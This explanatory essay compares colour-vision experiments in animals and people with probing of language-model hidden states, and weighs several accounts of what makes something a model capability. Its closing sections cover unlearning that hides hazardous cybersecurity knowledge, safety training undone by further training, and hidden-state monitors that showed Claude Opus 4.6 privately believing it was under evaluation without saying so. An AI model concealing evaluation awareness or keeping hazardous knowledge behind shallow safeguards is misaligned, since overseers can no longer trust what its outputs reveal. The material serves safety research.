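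Jacobs and colleagues concluded that the mammalian brain is plastic enough to gain a new dimension of sensory experience from a change in the receptors alone. Makous objected in a published comment that such a gain need not involve any rewiring. Benson and colleagues add that better discrimination does not necessarily mean a new dimension in how the brain represents colour. For instance, a mouse might notice that some lights produce a more uneven pattern across its mixed cones than others. Existing circuits for detecting texture could pick up this difference without any channel that compares M with L.

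### Adult monkeys treated with a virus

Animals that grew up with one eye closed had permanently impaired vision in that eye, even after it was opened, which suggested that a signal missing during development might never become usable. Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009), in *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, tested whether the same was true of colour. They injected adult male squirrel monkeys, which had grown up with only S and M cones, with a virus that carried the gene for the human L pigment. After treatment, an estimated 15 to 36 per cent of their M cones also made the L pigment, which shifted the sensitivity of those cones towards longer wavelengths.

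Two monkeys took a colour test before and after the treatment. On each trial, they looked for a coloured patch of dots among grey ones, in one of three positions, and received juice if they touched it. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkeys could not find the patch by brightness alone. The researchers recorded how saturated a colour had to be before a monkey found it 57 per cent of the time. They tested 16 hues three times each, which took more than a year. Before treatment, the monkeys always failed with a certain blue-green and a red-violet, which both look grey to an animal with only S and M cones, and they did not improve with practice.

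About 20 weeks after the injections, both monkeys began to find the two colours. Their thresholds averaged 0.08 units on a standard scale of colour differences. A female with three natural cone classes needed less than 0.03 units, so the treated monkeys could see the new colours but needed them more saturated. Untreated males tested over the same period continued to fail. A monkey from an earlier attempt, in which a faulty version of the virus had not measurably changed the cones, also showed no improvement a year after his injection.

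A new pigment can also change which colours an animal confuses without adding a dimension to its colour vision. Suppose a monkey has cells that subtract the M cone signal from the S cone signal, and the treatment turns some of the M cones into a new type, X. Cells connected to those cones now compute S − X.

| | Grey | Coloured light |
|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 10 |
| M | 20 | 22 |
| X | 20 | 18 |
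| S − M | −10 | −12 |
| S − X | −10 | −8 |
| Average of the two kinds of cell | −10 | −10 |

If later stages averaged the signals from the two kinds of cell, the monkey could not tell the coloured light from grey. It would still have two-dimensional vision, but the blue-green that looked grey to it would have moved to a slightly different wavelength. Mancuso and colleagues therefore tested more blue-greens across the range where the confusion could have moved. Both monkeys told all of them from grey, and could also tell the blue-green from the red-violet. Some later stage must have kept signals like S − M and S − X apart.

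The remaining question is whether that stage learned to do so. Mancuso and colleagues think no rewiring took place, and suggest that existing blue-yellow circuits may have carried the new dimension, as in the table. Their main evidence is that the monkeys improved in the same period that the new pigment reached high levels.

This rules out a learning process that takes many months but not one that takes days or weeks. In another monkey, a fluorescent protein delivered by a similar virus appeared faintly at nine weeks and was still increasing at 24. Electrical recordings from that monkey's retina showed no reliable response from the new pigment at 16 weeks and a strong one at 40. So the date when the pigment became useful is uncertain by several weeks. The two monkeys practised every day throughout, and their brains might have learned to sort the new signals while the pigment was still building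 up. Even so, the experiment shows that the adult brain can use a cone class it grew up without. The improvement lasted for more than two years.

### A simulated cortex that learns to see colour

Kotani and Ng, whose model of the cortex appeared earlier, switched learning off in a simulation to find out whether learning was necessary.

Each cone sends the simulated cortex a single number, so an evenly coloured patch arrives as a speckled pattern that depends on which cones it falls on. At first, the cortex has no information about where each cone is, which class it belongs to or how many classes there are. It estimates these properties and uses the estimates to turn the incoming signals into an image. It then shifts the image by the distance the eye has moved, converts it back into signals and compares these with the signals that actually arrive. If they differ, it adjusts its estimates.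 For example, if it has classified an L cone as an M cone, its predictions for that cone will be wrong whenever a red object moves across it.

Kotani and Ng then tested the model on simulated colour matches. After learning, it needed as many adjustable lights as it had cone classes, from one to four. The fourth class in this test was the pigeon-like one, since the human L' cone, as described earlier, gave a fourth dimension only with artificial colours. With three cone classes, the model had one dimension of colour after 700 learning steps, two after 1,200 and three only later. For a while, it had more cone classes than dimensions, like a weak tetrachromat, and further learning alone added the missing dimensions.

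In one control, Kotani and Ng used the raw signals of three cone classes as the model's final image, with no learning, and the result was one-dimensional. The result was also one-dimensional when they removed only the part of the model that fills in missing colours between neighbouring cones. These controls show that a mosaic of cones needs further processing before it supports colour vision, but not that the processing has to be learned, because Kotani and Ng did not test a cortex with fixed wiring designed for three cone classes.

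Kotani and Ng also simulated a version of the monkey experiment. After the model had learned to see with S and M cones, they changed about 60 per cent of the M cones so that they made L pigment. The model's colour vision stayed two-dimensional at first, and became three-dimensional when learning continued. The result was the same when the altered cones made equal amounts of both pigments or mixed them in random proportions. If the readout has to be learned, the new ability should appear some time after the pigment does, whereas existing circuitry could use the pigment immediately. The model's learning steps do not correspond to any number of days, so the monkeys' results are compatible with both explanations.

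Everyday experience is much less certain to be enough for a woman with a fourth cone class. As described earlier, Wachtler and colleagues' simulation and later ones gave conflicting results on whether natural scenes contain enough information for a brain to learn the fourth signal unsupervised, meaning without being told which answers are right.

Unlike everyday scenes, the experiments rewarded the mice and monkeys each time they chose the right light, and gave them thousands of trials or months of daily testing. The women in Jordan and colleagues' test had a short practice run and 90 practice trials before the 270 that counted. Their failures show what most carriers can do with little practice, but not whether long training with feedback would give them a fourth dimension of colour vision. If L' cells already send a distinct signal to the cortex, such training might teach the cortex to use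 it.

### A language model's final matrix during training

A language model's final matrix is a readout that researchers can observe as it is learned. All of the model's weights start out random, and training adjusts the matrix together with the layers before it. A hidden state may therefore contain some information before the matrix has suitable weights to express it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this lag in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points in training.

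He and colleagues call information available if a linear probe can decode it from the last hidden state, and natively expressed if the model's own final matrix prefers the right answer. To measure that preference, they compare two candidate words. If h is the hidden state, w⁺ is the matrix's list of weights for the correct word and w⁻ is its list for the incorrect one, the margin is

m = h·(w⁺ − w⁻)

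and the model prefers the correct word when m is greater than zero.

A hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the model's output. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is always 1, and the second is 2 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one. A probe that reads the second number is always right. Suppose also that, early in training, the weights for "are" minus the weights for "is" equal (−0.5, 0). The score for "are" is then 0.5 lower than the score for "is" whatever the subject, so the model always chooses "is" and gets half of a balanced test right. If training changes the difference in weights to (−0.5, 0.5), the score for "are" is 0.5 higher after a plural subject and 1.5 lower after a singular one. The model is now right every time, although the hidden states are the same.

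During real training, both factors change. If a hidden state changes by Δh and a word's weights by Δw, the word's score changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

and the score alone does not reveal which term was responsible. He and colleagues separate them with readout swaps, in which they take the hidden state from one checkpoint and multiply it by the final matrix from another. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a Pythia model with a billion parameters prefers "is" at step 1,000 of its training. The final matrix from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, prefers "are".

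### Subject number at step 512

The clearest gap appeared in the largest model tested, Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The table compares probes with that model's choices between two words at step 512 of 143,000, less than half a per cent of the way through training. It also includes two tests that gave different results, one of them on the billion-parameter Pythia-1B. "Best other matrix" is the most accurate final matrix from any intermediate checkpoint. He and colleagues chose it using half of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

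| Test | Probe before training (%) | Probe at step 512 (%) | Model at step 512 (%) | Best other matrix at step 512 (%) | Model at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is" or "are", 6.9B | 60 | 93 | 50 | 49 | 100 |
| Other verbs, 6.9B | 43 | 95 | 49 | 48 | 97 |
| "Himself" or "herself", 6.9B | 60 | 63 | 48 | 48 | 99 |
| Verb after a relative clause, 1B | 56 | 100 | 22 | 39 | 79 |

For verbs, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's hidden states while the model's output was at chance. In the "is" or "are" test, probes given only the words of the prompt, or random numbers in place of hidden states, stayed near chance. The probe did much better than it had on the untrained network, so training had made the subject's number easier to extract. For "himself" and "herself", the probe and the output improved together, so this gap between probe and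 output does not occur for every ability.

In the column for other matrices, none of the intermediate matrices read the subject's number from these hidden states. If only the final matrix had been behind, a matrix from later in training should have done so. The hidden states must therefore also have changed before the model could choose the right verb. At step 512, a probe could find a direction in them that separated singular from plural, but the model never used that direction to choose between verbs, at least at the checkpoints tested.

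Swapping in a later matrix on ordinary text gives more direct evidence that the matrix lags behind the hidden states. He and colleagues applied Pythia-1B's step-1,000 matrix to its hidden states from step 256, using text in nine languages. The model's average error in predicting the next token fell by 1.50 nats, which means the correct token's probability typically rose to about 4.5 times its previous value. For hidden states from step 512, the error fell by 0.15 nats, a typical rise in probability of about 16 per cent.

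But English made up only 2.3 per cent of the tokens in this test, compared with about 97 per cent of the text Pythia learned from. For English at step 256, the best matrix came from step 512 and raised the typical probability of the correct token by only about 5 per cent. The step-1,000 matrix roughly halved that probability. The large average gain therefore comes mostly from languages Pythia had rarely seen. For English, the step-256 matrix was only slightly behind the hidden states.

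The matrix was changing a great deal at this time. In all three Pythia models that He and colleagues examined, it reorganised most between step 512 and about step 1,600. They also trained probes to predict, from a word's weights in the matrix, whether the word belonged to a category such as animals. In the smallest model, the median accuracy for 35 categories rose from 50 per cent at the start of training to 87 per cent at the end, and all 35 had become decodable by step 1,000.

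By then, Pythia-1B was also using some of what its hidden states contained about subjects and verbs. He and his colleagues identified eight directions that mattered most when they applied the matrix from the end of training to hidden states from step 1,000. When they removed these directions and applied the model's own matrix, its accuracy fell from 78 to 50 per cent, even though the removal shortened the hidden states by at most 1 per cent.

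Some gaps between the probe's accuracy and the model's never closed. At the end of training, Pythia-1B chose correctly between "likes" and "like" only 79 per cent of the time after a phrase such as "The author that admires the senators", while the probe was still perfect. The probe had started near chance in this model, so most of the information became decodable during training. Long training therefore does not guarantee that a model will use everything a probe can find.

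He and colleagues also found lasting gaps for questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?". Those gaps mean less, because probes on the untrained network were right 86 to 89 per cent of the time. The probes probably learned each number's size from its token and made the comparison themselves.

### Changing how fast the matrix learns

To test whether the matrix's learning speed affects the gap, He and colleagues trained small models with 31 million parameters. All of them started from the same random weights and received the same text in the same order. Three differed only in the final matrix's learning rate, which controls how much its weights change at each step. The rate was a quarter of the usual value, the usual value or four times that.

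For these models, the probe predicted which of four frequency groups, from common to rare, the next token belonged to, a simpler property than grammar. Native expression was how often the model's own top-scoring token came from the correct group. Early in training, the model lagged further behind the probe when the matrix learned more slowly. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the usual and fast rates, and by step 2,048 at the slow rate.

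The results of swapping matrices between checkpoints agreed with this. In the slow model, the matrix from step 512 read the hidden states from step 256 better than their own matrix did, by 0.91 nats. In the fast model, the hidden states at every checkpoint tested were read best by their own matrix. Early in training, the fast model predicted text much better than the other two, but by the end, after 10 billion tokens, the three differed by no more than 0.06 nats. Learning the readout sooner made the information usable earlier but barely changed the model's final performance.

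This is better evidence of a cause than the observations on Pythia, because the researchers changed only one setting. It does not fully isolate the final matrix, since changing that matrix also changes the corrections sent back to earlier layers, and therefore the hidden states. He and colleagues trained only one model for each setting. The final matrix held about 42 per cent of these models' parameters, against about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models.

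Tests with two possible answers also provide little evidence about open-ended abilities. At the end of training, Pythia-6.9B ranked the right verb after a relative clause above the wrong one in 75 per cent of cases, but never ranked it first among all possible words. The model had become better at comparing the two verbs that the experimenters supplied, but it would have continued the same prompt with a different word.

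The lag also occurs mostly early in training. Once the matrix has reorganised, hidden states generally do best with a matrix from the same checkpoint or a neighbouring one. He and colleagues therefore think the lag matters most for studies that date when a model learns something and for forecasts based on briefly trained models. The hidden states of such a model may contain more than its output shows, so probing them may overestimate what the model can do.

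### Telling access from new learning

If a model fails a task but succeeds after further training, the training may have given it access to information it already had or taught it the task from scratch. The model's final performance can be the same in both cases. Comparing how much training it needs with how much a control model needs can help distinguish them, if the control lacks the information but is otherwise as similar as possible.

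Suppose a model gets three-digit additions wrong although a probe finds the right digits in its hidden states. After training on 200 more sums, it reaches 95 per cent accuracy on new ones. A control model in which probes do not find the digits needs 20,000 examples of the same training. (These numbers are invented.) The first model had much less to learn, most likely because it had already computed the digits and training connected them to its output. If both models had needed 20,000 examples, the digits would not have helped, and the first model would probably have learned to add much as the control did. If the first model had needed 8,000 and the control 20,000, that would suggest the existing information reduced the learning needed, but only partly.

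Researchers should count training steps as well as examples, because a model can go over the same examples many times. They should also use the same settings for both models. In the small Pythia-like models, the gap closed sooner when the final matrix learned faster, so a difference in learning rate could be mistaken for a difference in what the models contained.

Finding a fair control is harder. An untrained network lacks the digits, but it also lacks everything else a model gets from training, so it would learn slowly anyway. Erasing the digits from a trained model's hidden state with a method such as LEACE leaves the rest mostly intact. However, later layers may compute the digits again, and further training may teach earlier layers to store them in a form that the erasure misses. A closer match would be a second model trained the same way on text without arithmetic, although it would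 also have seen fewer numbers and so would differ in more than the digits.

Restricting which weights can change gives further evidence. If training only the final matrix is enough, the earlier layers must already have produced something that a weighted sum can turn into the answer. This does not prove that they had computed the answer, because a weighted sum can add numbers whose digits the network has only stored. The control model can help test for this too. If it stores the digits in the same form without adding them, and its final matrix learns the task just as quickly, the matrix is doing the addition.

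For facts, researchers can test the model on items that were not in the training. If training on questions about some products enables a model to answer questions about others, it must have had those other facts already, because the training didn't supply them. This reasoning is weaker for addition, because a model can learn the rule from one set of sums and apply it to another, so researchers need the comparison with a control for tasks of that kind.

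In the animal experiments, normal mice and untreated monkeys worked on the same tasks as the treated animals but did not learn to see the new colours, so practice alone could not have produced the ability. Because these controls lacked the new signal, they cannot show whether the treated animals already had a suitable readout or acquired one. To find out, researchers would have to compare treated adult monkeys with females that had three cone classes from birth. The treated monkeys would start training only once the pigment had reached its full level. If they then learned as quickly as those females, existing circuitry would be the better explanation. If they took much longer, their brains probably had to learn to separate the signals first.

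## When unread information counts as a capability

Suppose a little training lets Gemma print the right hundreds digit for "327+471", and the controls show that the digit was already in its hidden state. People could still disagree about whether the model was able to do the sum before training. Further measurements might not settle this, because the disagreement is partly about what "able" means.

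### An argument for yes

The case for saying that the model was able has three premises:

1. The model's hidden state carries the correct digit.
2. A simple function, such as a linear probe, extracts the digit from the hidden state.
3. A system can do whatever a simple function of its internal states can do.

If all three are true, the model can do the sum even though it printed something else.

The first premise is true of almost any transformer, because the final hidden state determines the prompt and the prompt determines the answer. Experiments can test the second. The argument then depends on the third, which moves from what researchers can do with a hidden state to what the model can do.

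The third premise has some support, because a language model's numbers must always pass through some function to become an answer that people can read. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin treat two such steps as background conditions of a test, not as parts of the model: the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the procedure that picks words from the model's scores. If a model gets credit for answers that reach the reader only through these steps, a linear probe might seem to be just another one.

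But the procedure that picks words is the same for every task and contains nothing about arithmetic, whereas researchers fit a digit probe's weights to labelled sums. The probe therefore contributes something of its own, and the third premise doesn't limit how much. In the earlier example, the hidden state only stored six digits, and the linear probe did all the addition.

The third premise can also be applied repeatedly. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each of them simple compared with the whole network. The last layer is a fairly simple function of the hidden states it receives, so by the third premise a copy of the model without that layer can do everything the full model can. By the same reasoning, a copy without the last two layers can do everything the first copy can, and so on. After 26 steps, the premise implies that the word embeddings alone have all the abilities of the trained model.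 One more step, for the tokenizer, implies that the typed text has them too.

### Limits and baselines

A defender of the argument can fix a class of permitted functions in advance and add a baseline. Under the revised third premise, a system can do a task if a permitted function extracts the answer from its internal states and no permitted function extracts it as well from the input. The argument about removing layers no longer works, because the function must get the answer from the hidden state in one step. The typed text no longer qualifies either, because it is the baseline.

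In simple cases we can count how much the extractor contributes. Whoever built Hewitt's puzzle box tossed a coin once to decide whether "blep" would mean true or false. A person decoding the box's output has to supply that one bit, and the same bit works for every later puzzle. If each solution lists the values of 100 variables, ten solutions contain up to 1,000 bits, nearly all of which come from the box. With the box that prints serial numbers, the decoder has to supply all the bits. A probe usually falls between these two cases, and the description-length measure discussed earlier estimates how much it contributes.

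This reply deals with the triviality but weakens the conclusion, because the revised argument shows only that the model has done work that makes the answer easier to get. To conclude that the model can give the answer, we also need an account of what an ability is, and there are at least four candidates.

### The information view

On the first account, unread information counts as a capability if it makes the answer easier to get. Hewitt argues that a system "knows exactly what it makes easier to predict", and supports this with an example he traces to Aaronson. One prime number is described as 2ᵏ − 1, for some particular k, and another as "the next prime after 2ᵏ − 1". Each description picks out exactly one number, but most people would say they know the first prime and not the second. Writing out the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 is quick, whereas finding the next prime means testing one candidate after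 another, and Hewitt knew of no method that stays fast as k grows. If the example used even numbers, people would say they knew both, because adding 2 takes hardly any work. Hewitt concludes that knowledge depends on how much work remains to get the answer.

The strongest version of the view, which includes the limits above, is that a system has a capability if permitted probes predict the answer better from its hidden states and a baseline together than from the baseline alone. Hewitt responds to the objection that the network may never use this information. He writes about knowledge rather than ability, but his response applies to both. He argues that people increasingly build on large networks by retraining them or feeding their middle layers into other systems. These people may never look at the network's original predictions, and they care about what they can extract from it. Hewitt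 also accepts that a better probe may later reveal more knowledge, so any experiment gives only a lower bound on what the network knows.

Whether unread information counts as a capability depends heavily on the baseline. Each cone's response is a weighted sum over the spectrum of the light, so the comparison that a weak tetrachromat lacks, L' − (M + L)/2, is also a weighted sum over the spectrum. A linear probe given the spectrum could compute it exactly. Her cones therefore make prediction easier only when the baseline is the responses of three ordinary cone classes, not when it is the light.

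An untrained network can also make an answer easier to predict. In the earlier example, T is 1 when exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on, and no linear probe can predict it from the switches. Suppose a network has a single unit with weights chosen at random, which computes

r = max(0, 1.3a + 0.9b − 1.1)

The value of r is 0.2 when only a is on, 1.1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum 1.44a + b − 2.22r equals T, apart from rounding. A linear probe with access to r succeeds, although nothing in the network has learned about the switches. Using a copy of the network with different random weights as a second baseline would rule out most such cases. A defender of the information view needs this extra condition to avoid crediting a network with abilities that come from chance.

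### The use view

Another possibility is that information gives a system an ability only if the system uses it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding develops a similar idea about representation. She proposes that a set of hidden states represents a property if the states carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and a state can misrepresent the property. She intends these criteria as building blocks for a theory, since philosophers disagree about the details.

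To test whether a system uses information, researchers would ideally remove it in the form that the later layers read. Nobody knows that form, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins. She considers every accurate probe that could plausibly resemble how the later layers read the information, for example linear probes no larger than necessary. The removal, called an ablation, must increase the uncertainty of all these probes' outputs. If a probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.95 and "plural" 0.05, its uncertainty is 0.29 bits. If both probabilities are 0.5 after the ablation, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The ablation should also leave other information intact. If the system then performs its task worse, it was using the information.

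Unread signals don't meet the third criterion, because they can't misrepresent anything. A hidden state misrepresents the input when it causes later layers to process the input as if it had a property it lacks. In one of Harding's imaginary examples, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. An unread signal can't cause an error like this, because no later layer responds to it. Any mistakes a researcher's probe makes when reading the signal are errors in the probe.

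Harding names the philosopher Ruth Millikan among those who emphasise the consumer of a representation, meaning whatever responds to it. Millikan's best-known example is the dance of a honeybee that has found nectar. On her account, the dance represents the nectar's location because other bees respond by flying there, which works only if the nectar is there. A scientist could film the dance and work out the same location, but that would not make the dance a representation. Similarly, a researcher's success in reading information from a network with a probe would not make that information a representation.

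On the use view, a signal counts as a capability only if some part of the system already uses it for the task in question. The task matters because a system can use a signal for one purpose but not another. For instance, a weak tetrachromat's L' cones contribute to her luminance channel, but no channel uses them to separate the two lights she confuses. In networks, it may be possible to look for the parts that use a signal by examining the connections themselves. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour.

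The main problem with the use view is that people keep abilities they are not using. A French speaker who spends the day speaking English can still speak French, though nothing she says that day depends on it. Ablating her knowledge of French would make no difference until someone addressed her in French. A defender can reply that researchers should test for use in conditions that call for the ability. This seems right, but the defender must then say which conditions those are.

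### The trying view

Philosophers have often explained being able to do something as meaning that you would do it if you tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this explanation to language models without assuming that a model has intentions. They count an output as an attempt at a task when the best explanation for it is that it is directed at that task.

They propose a practical test of whether a model is attempting a task, which is that its output should change when something relevant to the task changes and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question to ask for "the sum of" the two numbers should not. If the prompt begins by telling the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is still right, but it doesn't change when 23 becomes 24, so the model was not attempting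 to add.

Harding and Sharadin then define ability. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its attempts succeed reliably across many questions. These conditions include the style of prompt and the method of choosing words. An attempt that fails under one set of conditions may succeed under another, which helps explain why prompting techniques work. Putting solved examples in the prompt can get a model to attempt the right task, while asking it to write out its reasoning raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

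The definition concerns general abilities, which philosophers distinguish from the ability to do something on a particular occasion. A good batter can hit home runs, but may be unable to hit one off the next pitch. Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to a content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model and filter together cannot produce such outputs, but the model still has the general ability to produce them.

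By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model with a missing readout lacks the ability itself, not just an opportunity to use it. They identify a model by its architecture and parameters, which include the final matrix, so changing that matrix produces a different model. A filter sits outside the model and can be removed without changing it, so a filtered model is like a pianist with no piano, who has an ability she cannot exercise. A missing readout is more like never having learned to read music. Someone who hasn't learned lacks the ability to play from a score, even if the score is in front of her and contains every note.

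Some women with a fourth cone class might still have an unexercised ability. A strong L − M signal may be masking the signal from their L' cones. If so, weakening the L − M signal with a coloured light would change only the background conditions, so on the trying view these women had the ability all along.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a well-known weakness in this view. Suppose training stops a model from ever attempting to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. The model may still be such that it would succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can produce hate speech. They mention a possible repair by Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that some available action would lead to success. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring an action's availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as that action.

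A model that never attempts a task has no failed attempts, so it could satisfy the definition by default. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts a task on only a narrow range of questions. The definition also needs a minimum number of attempts to exclude models that never try.

### The budget view

The remaining view replaces a yes-or-no answer with a price. Elicitation means getting a model to perform a task by prompting, examples, steering or further training. Let M be a model, u a change of one of these kinds, and A(M, u) the model's accuracy on new questions after the change. The model's capability at budget c is

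P(c) = the highest A(M, u) over all changes u that cost at most c

P(0) is the model's accuracy with no changes. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so P(c) never falls as c rises.

Harding and Sharadin come close to this view in a footnote. They consider a retrained model to be a new model, so its success does not directly show what the old one could do. But if the retraining took very little computation, they count the success as indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. They also suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard an ability is to elicit. On the budget view, that amount is part of the capability itself.

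But with a big enough budget, training could turn almost any network into one that can add, so P(c) eventually becomes as uninformative as the accuracy of an unlimited probe. Comparison with a control model helps here too. In the invented example from the last section, one model reached 95 per cent accuracy after training on 200 sums, and the control needed 20,000. If the control is at 5 per cent after 200 sums, the two models are 90 points apart at that budget and almost level at 20,000. The difference at small budgets reflects what the first model already contained.

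The definition also needs a rule against changes that supply the answers. For example, an instruction to output 57 takes very little effort and gives the right answer to one sum. Requiring researchers to choose the change before they see the test questions, and to use the same change for all of them, prevents this. It is harder to compare the resources that different changes need, because there is no standard way to convert between an hour spent writing prompts, 200 labelled examples and an hour of computing. It may be better to report each resource separately. Nobody can try every possible change, so experiments only give a lower bound on P(c). Researchers who fail to elicit an ability may have missed a change that needs few resources and would have worked.

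The budget view overlaps with two of the others. If the only permitted change is to attach a linear probe, P(c) measures what a probe can extract, as on the information view. If only the prompt and other background conditions can be changed, the budget view comes close to the trying view. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which changes reveal an existing ability and which give the system a new one.

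### Six cases

The table applies the four views to cases from earlier sections. For the budget view, a small budget means some prompting, or training on a few hundred examples.

| System and task | Information view | Use view | Trying view | Budget view, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tetrachromat: tell apart two lights that differ only in the fourth signal | yes, compared with three cone classes | no | no | unknown |
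| Monkey before gene therapy: find a blue-green patch among grey dots | no | no | no | no |
| Pythia-6.9B at step 512: choose "is" or "are" | yes | no sign of use | no | probably yes |
| Gemma 2 9B: name an answer it never produced in 1,000 samples | only for recognising the answer | untested | no | untested |
| Network with random weights: add | no, compared with other random networks | no | no | no |
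| Gemma 2 2B with a digit probe attached: give a digit that Gemma alone gets wrong | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The views disagree most clearly about Pythia at step 512. A probe could read the subject's number from the hidden states, so on the information view the model already had the ability. But the model's preference between "is" and "are" did not follow the subject's number, so on the trying view it was not attempting to make the verb agree. A different style of prompt might have changed that preference, so this conclusion is provisional.

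The answer is different on the budget view because the repair should take so little work. Since the final matrix and a linear probe do the same kind of calculation, someone could adjust the matrix's columns for "is" and "are" until their difference matched the probe's weights. Apart from a constant, the model would then choose between the words as accurately as the probe. The change might spoil its scores for those words in other sentences, so the repair would be good only for this task.

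The information and use views disagree about the weak tetrachromat for the same reason they disagree about Pythia. But a researcher can rewrite two columns of a matrix, while nobody knows how to add a channel to a woman's visual system or whether training would do it. Her entry under the budget view will stay unknown until someone gives carriers long training with feedback. If a few weeks of practice gave many of them a fourth dimension of colour vision, then under the budget view this would be an ability that took little training to elicit. A supporter of the use view would describe the same result as a new ability.

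All four views agree that the monkey lacked the capability before treatment, because its two cone classes gave it no signal that distinguished the blue-green from grey. Gene therapy added such a signal, whereas elicitation is supposed to work with signals a system already has. If adding receptors counted as elicitation, an animal would be capable of seeing anything an engineer could build a detector for. The budget view therefore needs a list of permitted changes as well as a limit on resources.

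Whether Gemma has the capability to give an answer it never produced depends on how we describe the task. The probe recognised the answer once someone had supplied it. The task in the table is to name the answer, which Gemma failed to do in 1,000 attempts. A small probability of producing the answer is not enough to count as being able to name it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random and could therefore print any text, and they think it has almost no abilities worth discussing.

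Someone with a large enough budget could draw more samples. If the model gives the correct answer once in 100,000 attempts, a set of 1,000 samples has about a 1 per cent chance of containing it, and a set of 300,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. But the larger set also contains many more wrong answers. The probe would have to rank the correct answer above all of them, and the published result does not show whether it could.

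Adding a probe to Gemma changes which system the question is about. The probe uses the digit, so the combined system uses information that Gemma alone may not. The combined system also succeeds more often when it tries than Gemma does alone. Harding and Sharadin would treat the probe as part of the system being tested if it stayed in place for every test, and they think that sufficiently complex additions create a new model. On the budget view, the combined system needs no changes, while Gemma alone needs the probe, which Sun and colleagues trained on 560 sums, and that counts against its budget. The information view is the only one on which attaching the probe makes no difference, because the digit was already extractable.

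Harding and Sharadin also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. An inexperienced programmer might be able to create malware with help from a model that can't create it alone. Similarly, a researcher may be able to find the hundreds digit using Gemma's hidden states even if Gemma can't print it. It is often better to describe a successful probe as something a researcher can do with the model, because that description includes everything that contributed to the success.

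### Predicting ordinary behaviour

It is easier to choose between the views when we know why someone is asking. A shop that wants a model to add up customers' bills needs to know what the model will print. A correct digit that never reaches the output doesn't help the shop, so the relevant quantity is P(0), or P(c) with only the changes the shop will make.

Harding and Sharadin similarly describe abilities that belong to a particular setting. They imagine a man, Kevin, who has memorised which vases in a set are genuine Ming and which are forgeries. He cannot detect forgeries in general, but he could work for an auctioneer who only showed him those vases. To judge whether a model is fit for a job, people should therefore test it on the questions it will be given in that job, and vary only what its users can vary. Users of a chatbot on a website can usually vary only the wording of the prompt.

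Even for this purpose, tests of use can add to measurements of accuracy, because a model that relies on the right information is more likely to stay accurate when the questions change. Harding and Sharadin cite an experiment in which BERT did well at deciding whether one sentence followed from another, largely by relying on shortcuts such as shared words. Its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, which its accuracy on the original examples would not have predicted.

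Comparing two models on the same prompt can be unfair, because the prompt may suit one and handicap the other. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models with each under the conditions in which its attempts are most successful. This would be the wrong comparison for a business that is going to use one fixed prompt.

### What cheap training could bring out

Someone deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know what other people could make it do. A model that refuses dangerous requests, or answers them wrongly, may answer them well after a short training run. Harding and Sharadin note that people can easily undo some safety training with further training. P(0) is then a poor guide to the risk, and the budget should match the resources a likely attacker would have.

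In unlearning, developers train a model to perform badly on a hazardous subject in the hope that it will lose the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on hazardous cybersecurity questions. They found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model with hidden knowledge resembles one whose hidden states contain an answer that its final matrix has not yet learned to express, except that it could express the knowledge before the unlearning training interfered.

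On the use view, a model like this might count as having lost the ability. That could be accurate enough for predicting what the model will tell an ordinary user, but it would be dangerously reassuring to someone deciding whether to release the weights. A successful probe does not settle whether the model has the ability either. If the probe detects only that a passage is about hacking, the model may still need a great deal of training before it can produce working instructions. Direct attempts to restore the ability are better evidence, especially if they use a control model that never had the knowledge.

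### Signals that developers read for themselves

Information can matter for monitoring even if the model never expresses it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. That evidence can include hidden states, if the person monitoring has access to them. A developer can then act on a signal that the model does not use, just as the physiologist can record from individual cones.

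AI companies have become more interested in this approach because models now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. He also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore sees a more urgent need for monitors that inspect hidden states directly.

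One of the company's tools translates hidden states into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated in cases where it did not say so. The researchers supported their main examples with other methods. That support matters because the describing model is itself a large language model, a far more powerful extractor than a linear probe, and might add plausible details that the hidden state does not contain.

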